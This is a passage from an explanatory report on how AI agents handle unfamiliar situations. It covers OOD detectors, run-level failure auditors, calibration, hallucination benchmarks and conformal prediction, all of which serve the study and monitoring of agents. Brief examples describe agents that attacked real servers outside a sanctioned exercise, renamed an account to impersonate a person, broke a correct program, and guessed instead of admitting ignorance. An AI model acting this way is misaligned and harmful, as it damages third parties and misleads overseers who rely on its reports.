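Some researchers try to build the causal model directly. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies and Blüml, 2025) presents COMET, a program that searches for equations describing how the objects in an environment move and affect each other. A language model then labels the variables so that people can understand them. COMET is meant to let an agent plan with these equations instead of relying on accidental patterns. The approach seems best suited to environments with a few distinct objects and simple laws, and an office network would be much harder to describe this way.

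### When training leaves the answer open

Even a perfect causal model would leave some questions unanswered. The robot that learned to make coffee on a counter without a vase might correctly predict that its arm will knock over and break a vase that now stands there, but it could not infer from its training whether that matters.

Let B be the hypothesis that breaking a vase is bad and N the hypothesis that it makes no difference. The two hypotheses predict exactly the same training episodes, D, because no episode contained a vase. By Bayes' rule,

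$$\frac{P(B\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid B)}{P(D\mid N)}\times\frac{P(B)}{P(N)}=1\times\frac{P(B)}{P(N)}$$

The odds stay the same however many cups of coffee the robot makes in training. Randomizing the colour of the counter would not change them, and group DRO could not give more weight to episodes with vases because there are none. Developers who thought of vases could add some to the training, but they would also have to decide whether to penalize the robot for breaking them, so they would be supplying the missing information themselves.

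A robot built on a large language model would probably treat unfamiliar objects more sensibly than one trained only to make coffee, because the model has learned from a great deal of text about people and their belongings, including vases. But the robot can't work out from general knowledge whether the owner has put a particular vase out to throw away. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but it could not have learned from any amount of training whether that company had agreed to take part in the exercise.

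Wang and colleagues make the same point about models in general. If the right answer depends on a fact that the model has not learned and cannot work out from what it observes in deployment, no adjustment to the model will supply that fact. Their examples are private documents and events after training. Their argument is informal but hard to dispute on this point. The robot would have to get the answer elsewhere, for instance by asking the owner before it reaches past the vase.

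## Detecting unfamiliar situations while the agent runs

Before the coffee robot can ask its owner about the vase, it has to notice that the vase is new. An OOD detector runs alongside an agent and raises an alarm when the agent's situation looks unlike those it was trained on. Researchers have developed most detectors for image classifiers, and the few comparisons that test detectors on agents have had less encouraging results.

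### From a score to an alarm

A detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Developers seldom have examples of the unfamiliar inputs the agent will encounter in deployment, so they usually set the threshold using familiar ones. They score some held-back training inputs and choose a threshold that, say, 5% of those scores exceed.

Most scores reuse a network that already does another job, such as sorting images into classes. Its second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, z(x), and its last layer turns them into one number per class, the logits f_c(x). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

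$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp f_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp f_k(x)}$$

The simplest score is the highest class probability, max_c p(c|x). A low value suggests that the input is unfamiliar, on the assumption that a network spreads its probability over several classes when an input doesn't clearly resemble any of them.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards their overall level. With two classes, logits of 12 and 4 give a highest probability of 99.97%, and so do logits of 4 and −4. The energy score keeps the level:

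$$E(x)=-\log\sum_c \exp f_c(x)$$

The energy is about −12 in the first case and −4 in the second. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so the detector treats the second input as less familiar.

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the network's answer and uses its features. Developers first calculate the average features μ_c of each class and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

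$$D(x)=\min_c\,(z(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix Σ makes unusual deviations count for more. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the distance when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 when it is 10. A related method, Deep SVDD, trains a separate network to map all the training inputs into as small a sphere as possible, and scores a new input by its distance from the sphere's centre.

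An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. The networks should agree on familiar inputs, because the data forced them to, but they may disagree elsewhere. The usual measure of disagreement is

$$I=H\big(\text{average of the predictions}\big)-\text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If one network is certain that a picture shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of one bit. Each network's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement is one bit. If both networks answer 50–50, the disagreement is zero, since they agree that the picture is ambiguous.

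The last family uses a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs themselves. The detector flags an input if the model assigns it a low likelihood, p(x).

### AUROC, false alarms and base rates

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

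AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Many papers therefore also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. This rate is usually abbreviated FPR95, but some papers use the same abbreviation for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector fails to flag when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

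Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and in practice this matters a great deal. Consider an agent that takes 10,000 steps, of which 10 are unfamiliar, with a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar steps and flags 5% of familiar ones. It raises 9.5 correct alarms on average and 0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5 false ones, or 509 in total. The probability that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.001\times0.95}{0.001\times0.95+0.999\times0.05}\approx1.9\%$$

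where π is the share of unfamiliar steps, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Someone checking the alarms would go through about 54 of them for each real one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

False alarms are a bigger problem in long tasks. If they are independent, a 5% rate per step gives a 100-step run a 99.4% chance of at least one, so a detector that stopped the agent at every alarm would stop almost every run. An automatic check that takes little compute might be practical after each alarm, but pausing for a person to review it usually would not be.

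### Uncertainty, distance and unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that refining these scores will not solve the problem. The highest class probability shows whether a network is uncertain about which class to choose, and the Mahalanobis distance shows whether an input produces unusual features, but neither directly measures whether the input came from a different distribution. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate them. If an airplane happens to have one of those features, the network may classify it as a dog with high confidence.

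To demonstrate this, they trained a network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network was never trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs as unfamiliar, barely better than guessing.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error a better formula could remove. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using the features of four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Although the classifier learned from examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have, it could not clearly separate the two groups in the hardest collections. A more flexible classifier might have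 done better, but the result suggests that the features lacked much of the information needed to tell the groups apart.

The features contained some information for detecting unfamiliar images, but it was diluted by less useful features. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those combinations required the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one collection of images made detection worse on others. Detection improved slowly as networks grew larger. Even with the largest network, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier with access to the answers fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

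Uncertainty scores flagged familiar inputs as unfamiliar and missed inputs that were unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network has good reason to be unsure which label to give. The scores barely separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of around 0.6. They also missed unfamiliar inputs when the network was confident about them. Across 14 networks, at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

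Another problem with ensembles is that their networks' predictions become more similar as the training data grow, even on inputs unlike anything in the data. In a small test with three classes and a mathematical approximation of an ensemble, more training data made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

Developers can also include unfamiliar inputs in training. One method, outlier exposure, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers. This improved the detection of most kinds of new object, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects. Another option is to add an "anything else" class. When Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, it put bottles and cans in the extra class but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

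### Predicting errors instead

A developer might reply that unfamiliarity is harmless in itself and that a detector only needs to predict mistakes. If a network trained on photographs correctly recognizes a drawing of a cat, no alarm is necessary. An alarm can be useful for an ambiguous photograph, even a familiar one, because the network may misclassify it.

This reply answers part of the criticism. In one of Li and colleagues' language experiments, a model was right 96.3% of the time on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that may contradict each other. An uncertainty threshold that accepted 95% of those pairs also accepted over 95% of the examples from SNLI and over 92% from QNLI, two other collections. SNLI sets the same task with different sentences, so the model may often have been right about them, in which case no alarm was needed. QNLI sets a different task, deciding whether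 a sentence contains the answer to a question. The model had no suitable answer to give, but its uncertainty scores usually still looked normal.

The reply fails in cases like QNLI. If an input belongs to none of the classes a network knows, any answer is a mistake, and a confident mistake gives no warning. The network that had never seen a dog could not have used its features to predict its errors about dogs, because those features hardly distinguished dogs from cats.

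Li and colleagues accept that developers often want a system to cope with mild changes, not merely flag them. Some evidence also suggests that predicting errors works better than measuring distance for deciding when a robot needs help. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates whether a robot will complete its task. Across 300 simulated episodes, the robot succeeded 94.7% of the time when it got help in the 10% that this method rated least promising. The rate was 90.3% when the episodes were selected by Mahalanobis distance, and 88.7% with no help. The difference between the two methods is 13 episodes, and their confidence intervals overlap.

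### Generative models

Generative models can also mistake unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones, even though, unlike the cat-and-dog network, they have to learn what the training data look like and not only what separates the classes. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs from CIFAR-10.

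Likelihood here is measured in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for house numbers. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged unlikely images would have flagged a photograph of a dog before almost any house number. The same happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

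An input with many dimensions can have a high likelihood without being typical. A bell-shaped distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, assigns the highest likelihood to its exact centre, but nearly all of its samples lie about 55 units away. Nalisnick and colleagues give a related explanation for a simplified version of their model. The likelihoods depend partly on the average and variance of the images, and house numbers vary less than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

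Li and colleagues add that even a perfect model of the familiar inputs can be the wrong detector. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}$$

and a generative model supplies only the lower half. In their example, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true model of the familiar inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. An absurd model centred far below 0 simply flags the larger numbers and reaches about 0.92. However, the absurd model wins only because the unfamiliar numbers happen to be high. A developer who didn't know that would be right to watch both sides.

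### What a detector can learn from familiar data

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) examine when any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Under the standard definition they use, a problem is learnable if some method, given enough data, will very probably get close to the best achievable result. They prove that detection is not learnable in several settings.

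For example, suppose all the training inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. In one deployment, the unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, so the best detector accepts everything up to 1. In another, they lie between 0.5 and 1 and are so common that the best detector rejects that whole range. The training data are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which detector a learning method should produce.

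Fang and colleagues also point out that the conditions of some of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they offer theoretical support for some existing methods. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Roughly, they distinguish between requiring one amount of data to be enough in every case and letting the amount vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive when the amount can vary, and the paper provides algorithms for the learnable cases. But a developer who doesn't know which case applies may still not know how much data is enough.

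### Detectors on CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the right-hand wall. Whenever a detector signaled that the agent should ask for help, a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, supplied the next move. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels.

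Five of the detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next move, such as the probability of its most likely action. The experimenters set the thresholds using training levels. For example, the agent would ask for help when this probability was lower than in 80% of training steps. All five detectors did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked for help when it came across the misplaced coin. Most of its requests came at the far wall, after it had missed the coin.

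Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, hoping it would flag the coin as soon as it appeared in an unusual place. With raw images as input, it barely beat the uncertainty scores. It did better with the agent's internal features, but its alarms showed no connection to the coin. Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat the uncertainty scores and roughly tied with Deep SVDD.

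To find out whether a better detector was possible, the experimenters trained two by reinforcement learning on the test levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. Both far outperformed every other method. The detector that used images triggered a help request in 11.4% of steps with a coin present and never without one. The one that used the agent's internal features triggered a request in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. The agent's features apparently don't represent the coin at all.

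In 2026, Czempin, Trinh and colleagues ran a comparison in which the expert kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked for help. Plaut, a co-author of both studies, reports that the best method was again to ask with a fixed probability q at each step. The other top method used the probability of the agent's most likely action to decide when to ask. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did no better than picking the agent or the expert at random at the start of each level.

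Plaut interprets the winning rule as a judgement that an agent still working on a task after a long time probably needs help. The rule doesn't measure time, but the chance that the agent has asked by step t is

$$1-(1-q)^t$$

With q at 1%, the chance that the agent has asked for help at least once is about 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. An agent that has missed the coin stays in the level, so it will probably ask eventually. The delay is acceptable in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. If the agent had been about to wipe a database, the request would usually have come too late to prevent it.

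### Nineteen environments

CoinRun might be unusually difficult, but a wider comparison also found no method that was reliably best. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks, to test ways of deciding when to ask an expert.

They assumed that developers have no access to the expert or the deployment conditions while building the detector, so they chose the thresholds in a simulation. A deliberately undertrained copy of the agent stood in for the struggling agent, and the fully trained agent stood in for the expert. Using the real test conditions instead hardly improved the results in most environments, although CoinRun was an exception. The method requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will perform after deployment.

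No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Scores based on the agent's action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Deep SVDD was the only dedicated OOD detector tested, so the comparison is little guide to how others, such as the Mahalanobis distance, would perform. As on CoinRun, policies trained with reinforcement learning on the test conditions did much better in many environments. In 15 environments, these policies did better with raw observations than with only the agent's internal information. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to perform a task may not learn useful signs of its own uncertainty.

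### Judging whole runs

A detector that examines one step at a time can miss an error that is only visible in context. The agent that had renamed its own account "Alex Turner" kept waiting for Alex's reply, and each of its updates looked reasonable by itself. A detector with access to the whole run could connect the renaming to the missing reply.

Several recent systems predict whether a run will fail from everything the agent has done so far. SAFE does this for robots, using a model's internal features. TRACES tracks how signs of risk change during a run, and AgentForesight learns from runs in which people have marked the decisive error. OAT is closer to ordinary OOD detection because it learns how successful runs develop and detects departures from that pattern. However, it uses those departures to locate errors in runs that have already failed.

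Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Discern*, train a language model as an auditor on recorded runs of multi-agent systems with known outcomes. The training alternates between two steps. In the first, the method searches for a small change V to some of the auditor's weights that makes its predictions worse:

$$\hat V\approx\arg\max_{\|V\|\le\gamma,\ \text{rank}(V)\le r}\;\mathcal{L}(\Theta,V)$$

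Θ stands for the auditor's trainable parameters and ℒ for its prediction error on a batch of partial runs. The limits γ and r keep the change small and simple. In the second step, the method keeps this change in place and adjusts Θ to reduce the error. This trains the auditor on harder versions of existing runs, so developers don't need to collect new ones. After training, the auditor works without the change.

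Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds to limit false alarms over a whole run, because a 5% false-alarm rate at each step would make one nearly certain in a long run. They convert each score to a percentile among successful runs at the same step, record the highest percentile that each successful run reaches, and choose a cutoff that only about 5% of those maxima exceed.

The table compares some of the methods on two collections of agent runs. Here "false alarms" means the share of successful runs that a method flags when it catches 95% of failures.

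| Method | AFTraj-2K: AUROC | False alarms | StepShield: AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average unlikelihood of the text | 0.48 | 99% | 0.58 | 88% |
| Average entropy of the next word | 0.66 | 91% | 0.58 | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge | 0.71 | 100% | 0.96 | 39% |
| SAFE | 0.93 | 56% | 0.79 | 64% |
| Dream2Discern | 0.96 | 32% | 0.94 | 53% |

Likelihood and uncertainty scores applied to text (the first two rows) were of little use. Zhang and colleagues computed them with a separate model, Qwen3-8B, so the agents' own probabilities might be more informative. The auditor did much better on AFTraj-2K, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model that Anthropic has since replaced, separated failures from successes slightly better on StepShield.

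A false-alarm rate of 32% is still high. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, the auditor would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 288, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be right. With the StepShield rate of 53%, the share would fall to about 17%. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

Warnings can also come too late. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, the auditor judged 91% of AFTraj-2K runs and 88% of StepShield runs correctly, but it scored 73% and 56% on a measure that also rewards early detection. In one successful case, an agent testing a correct program for finding a median replaced it with one that found the maximum. The auditor flagged the run at that step, two steps before the test failed.

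Most of the accuracy comes from ordinary training on known outcomes. In the researchers' comparison, the AUROC was 0.94 on both collections without the search for harder versions, and 0.96 and 0.95 with it. The auditor is therefore limited by its collection of past failures. It is reassuring that the StepShield test used types of incident that were absent from the auditor's training, but an agent in a new setting could still fail in a way that is out-of-distribution for the auditor too.

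### A familiar scene with one changed relation

Unfamiliar situations are hardest to detect when every object is familiar and only the relation between two of them has changed. In CoinRun, the agent has seen plenty of coins, walls and enemies. The only change is that the coin, which takes up very few pixels, is no longer next to the wall.

A detector that measures an input's overall distance from the average can easily miss a change in a single feature. For example, in a network with 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance of a familiar input from the average is about 100 and typically varies by about 14. Moving one feature by 3 standard deviations adds only 9 on average. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector would catch about 16% of these changes. A detector that monitored only the relevant feature would catch 85%, but its developers would have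 to know in advance which feature to monitor.

The Mahalanobis distance can, in principle, detect a broken relation between two features. If the coin and the wall always move together in training, the covariance matrix captures this, and even a small gap between them produces a large distance. But this requires features that represent both positions, and the CoinRun agent's features apparently omit the coin. A network keeps information that helps it perform its task, and representing a relation that never changes in training doesn't help.

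Language-model agents have much richer features, but they can have the same problem. In the 2026 intrusions, the agents ran familiar commands against servers that resembled those in their exercises but weren't part of them. When developers know which difference matters, they can check for it directly. An alarm for connections to any address not on a list of the exercise's addresses would have flagged these attacks without measuring how unfamiliar the situation was.

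## Measuring whether the agent's confidence can be trusted

A list of permitted addresses only protects against differences that somebody anticipated. For other differences, developers may have to rely on the agent's confidence in its beliefs, such as that a server is a dummy. This only helps if the agent's confidence is related to how often it is right. An agent is well calibrated if the two match, so that 80% of the beliefs it holds with 80% confidence are true.

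Smolin and Wilder measured consistency, which is different from calibration. A model could pass their test while consistently assigning 95% confidence to claims that are true 60% of the time.

### Expected calibration error

Suppose an office agent makes 100 predictions about whether it could restore a file after deleting it, and gives its confidence in each. Testers group the predictions by confidence and count how many in each group were correct.

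| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|=0.2\times0+0.3\times0.15+0.5\times0.15=0.12$$

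The agent is overconfident in every group, by 12 percentage points on average. This result is noisy because the groups are small. With only 20 predictions, the share correct can easily be 11 points off by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would show some error.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent can also get a perfect ECE without being useful. If the office agent gave 69% every time, its ECE would be zero, because 69 of the 100 predictions were correct, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the risky files. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), penalizes both inaccurate confidence and failure to separate risky files from safe ones. The agent in the table scores 0.220, and one that always gave 69% would score 0.214.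 An agent that kept the three groups but gave 55%, 60% and 80% would score best of the three, at 0.202.

### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant T before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f_c(x)/T)}{\sum_k\exp(f_k(x)/T)}$$

Developers choose the T that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a held-back part of the training data. If the logits for two possible answers differ by 4, the network is 98% confident in the higher one, and dividing them by a T of 2 reduces this to 88%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that this simple method was often the most effective of those it tested.

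T is a single number fitted only to familiar data, so it can be wrong in new conditions. Suppose that in those conditions the network is right only 60% of the time when its logits differ by 4. The correct T would now be about 10, but the network still uses 2 and reports 88% confidence.

Sometimes no value of T would correct the agent's confidence. In the invented server example, the agent put the chance of a real server at 17%, which was right in training, but the correct figure in deployment was 95%. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, and the agent's log-odds are −1.6 when they should be +3.0. Because T is positive, the result would still be negative, so the agent's estimate would stay below 50%. To correct its starting odds, the agent would have to add log 99, or about 4.6, to its log-odds.

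Ovadia and colleagues measured how temperature scaling performs as inputs become less like the training data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but the ECE rose considerably as the distortion increased. The corrected networks were still better calibrated than uncorrected ones. However, in a test with online advertisements, where they replaced some of the input data with random values, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

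Ensembles held up best in most of these tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But these networks were small by current standards, and Li and colleagues found that agreement among ensembles grew with more training data, which is a reason for caution. An ensemble also wouldn't help with the server, because five agents trained on the same 99-to-1 mixture would all arrive at 17%.

### The probabilities of chat models

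A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it chooses can serve as its confidence. This works fairly well for a model that has only learned to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) reprints OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

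Training on text prediction minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gives 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time, with two possible answers, its average loss is 0.76. Lowering its confidence to 70% would reduce the loss to 0.61, so training pushes it towards calibration. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers pushes it away from calibration. A model that picks the more likely answer 70% of the time is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, and one that always picks it is right in 70%. The model therefore gets more reward by moving its probabilities towards 0 and 1, regardless of what it knows.

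Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five collections of multiple-choice questions, with two phrasings of the instructions. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were not significantly better calibrated. The probabilities still helped predict which answers were correct. The table shows the AUROC, here the chance that a correct answer has a higher probability than a wrong one, for some of the models.

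| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 52% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 86% |

More accurate models were usually better at this, with a correlation of 0.83. A model can rank its answers well and still be miscalibrated. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. These probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, but anyone who took the 0.8 literally would expect four out of five of those answers to be right, when all of them are wrong.

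Developers can therefore use the probabilities to rank answers by risk. If a reviewer has time to check only 20 of an agent's 100 answers, it makes sense to check the 20 with the lowest probabilities. But developers can't use the probabilities directly to calculate expected harm. An agent that should stop whenever the chance of hitting a real target exceeds 1% needs an accurate estimate of that chance, which a ranking doesn't provide.

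Turning a ranking into a rule for when to decline requires a cutoff, and Plaut and colleagues chose theirs with just 20 labelled questions. Needing so few makes it practical to choose a new cutoff for each setting, which matters because a cutoff from one setting may not suit another. However, their models date from 2024 or earlier and answered with a letter immediately. When a model reasons at length first, the probability of the final letter may mostly reflect how clearly the reasoning pointed to it, even if the reasoning was wrong.

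### Hallucination rates in autumn 2026

A model can also express its confidence by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent firm that evaluates AI models, consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

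This rate is the share of questions a model answered incorrectly, out of all those it either answered incorrectly or declined. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%, although it got only 20% of all the questions wrong.

The rates in the next table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

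| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The setting can make a large difference. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was about 4%.

A model with a lower rate may still answer fewer questions correctly. The firm also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 11% means that it got about 5% of all questions wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a rate of 50%, which imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus answered more questions correctly, but a smaller share of the answers it gave were right, about 79% compared with 93% for Carbon.

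The rate can also make a careful model look reckless. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 80 questions with 90% confidence and declines 20 that it knows little about would get 72 right and 8 wrong, so its rate would be 8/28, or 29%. Without the 20 obscure questions, its rate would be 100%, because it would have declined none. The test counts every wrong answer as a guess, even when the model had good reason to believe it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies a rate of around 57%.

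Companies also use "hallucination rate" to mean different things. The first version of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave the model a rate of 4.2%, according to Fortune (2026), while Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51%.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because the usual tests reward it. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than declining to answer however small p is. A model that always admits its uncertainty will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate it below a passable answer that contains made-up facts.

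They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a confidence target of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. Artificial Analysis' net score deducts 1 point, so a model maximizing it should guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold is far too low for an agent about to delete somebody's files.

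The argument also applies to agents. Lv and colleagues' reinforcement-trained agent had never earned a reward for refusing, and it assumed a distance when its tool failed. Supervised training with examples of refusal taught the same model to refuse almost every task of that kind. This comparison is better evidence than the survey of benchmarks, which shows that the incentive exists but not how much of the guessing it causes.

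Scoring has begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers, and gave the same reason for doing so. The October version of the firm's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that has answered 60% of the questions correctly and declined the rest would raise its expected index score with one more guess only if it were more than about 56% sure of the answer. But the index gives another 10% to a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

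OpenAI's models have not improved steadily. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. On the updated test, it then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Better scoring would also leave part of the problem unsolved. To decline when p is below t, a model needs a reasonable estimate of p, and a change of conditions can make that estimate wrong. The agent with the server is 83% sure of the wrong answer, so with any target below 83% it would go ahead instead of saying "I don't know".

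### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. For example, when the office agent needs to know what happens to deleted files on a machine, developers might want the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

They begin with 99 machines that the agent did not train on and for which they know the answer. For each one, they calculate a score, 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the correct answer, so a high score means that the truth surprised the agent. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff, q. In general, with n examples and an accepted error rate of α, they take the score at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. On a new machine x, the set contains every answer whose score would not exceed the cutoff:

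$$C(x)=\{\,y:\;1-p(y\mid x)\le q\,\}$$

If q is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 15%. An agent that gives 70% to a recycle bin, 20% to a nightly backup and 10% to permanent deletion would keep only the first two.

If the new machine comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even for a poor agent, but a poor agent produces larger sets, often so large that they are useless.

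The 90% guarantee is an average over all machines. If only 5% of the machines delete files permanently, the sets could omit the right answer on every one of those machines, where mistakes are irreversible, and the agent could still meet the guarantee by being right on the other 95%.

### Conformal prediction under a changed distribution

The counting argument depends on exchangeability, which means the new machine could have been any of the 100 as far as anyone can tell. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If half the machines in deployment deleted files permanently, the sets that were right 95% of the time would be right only half the time, and the agent would get no sign of the difference.

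Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift, when only the inputs change. Each of the old examples gets a weight equal to the density ratio, which is how much more common such an input is in deployment than it was in the original data:

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{deployment}}(x)}{P_{\text{training}}(x)}$$

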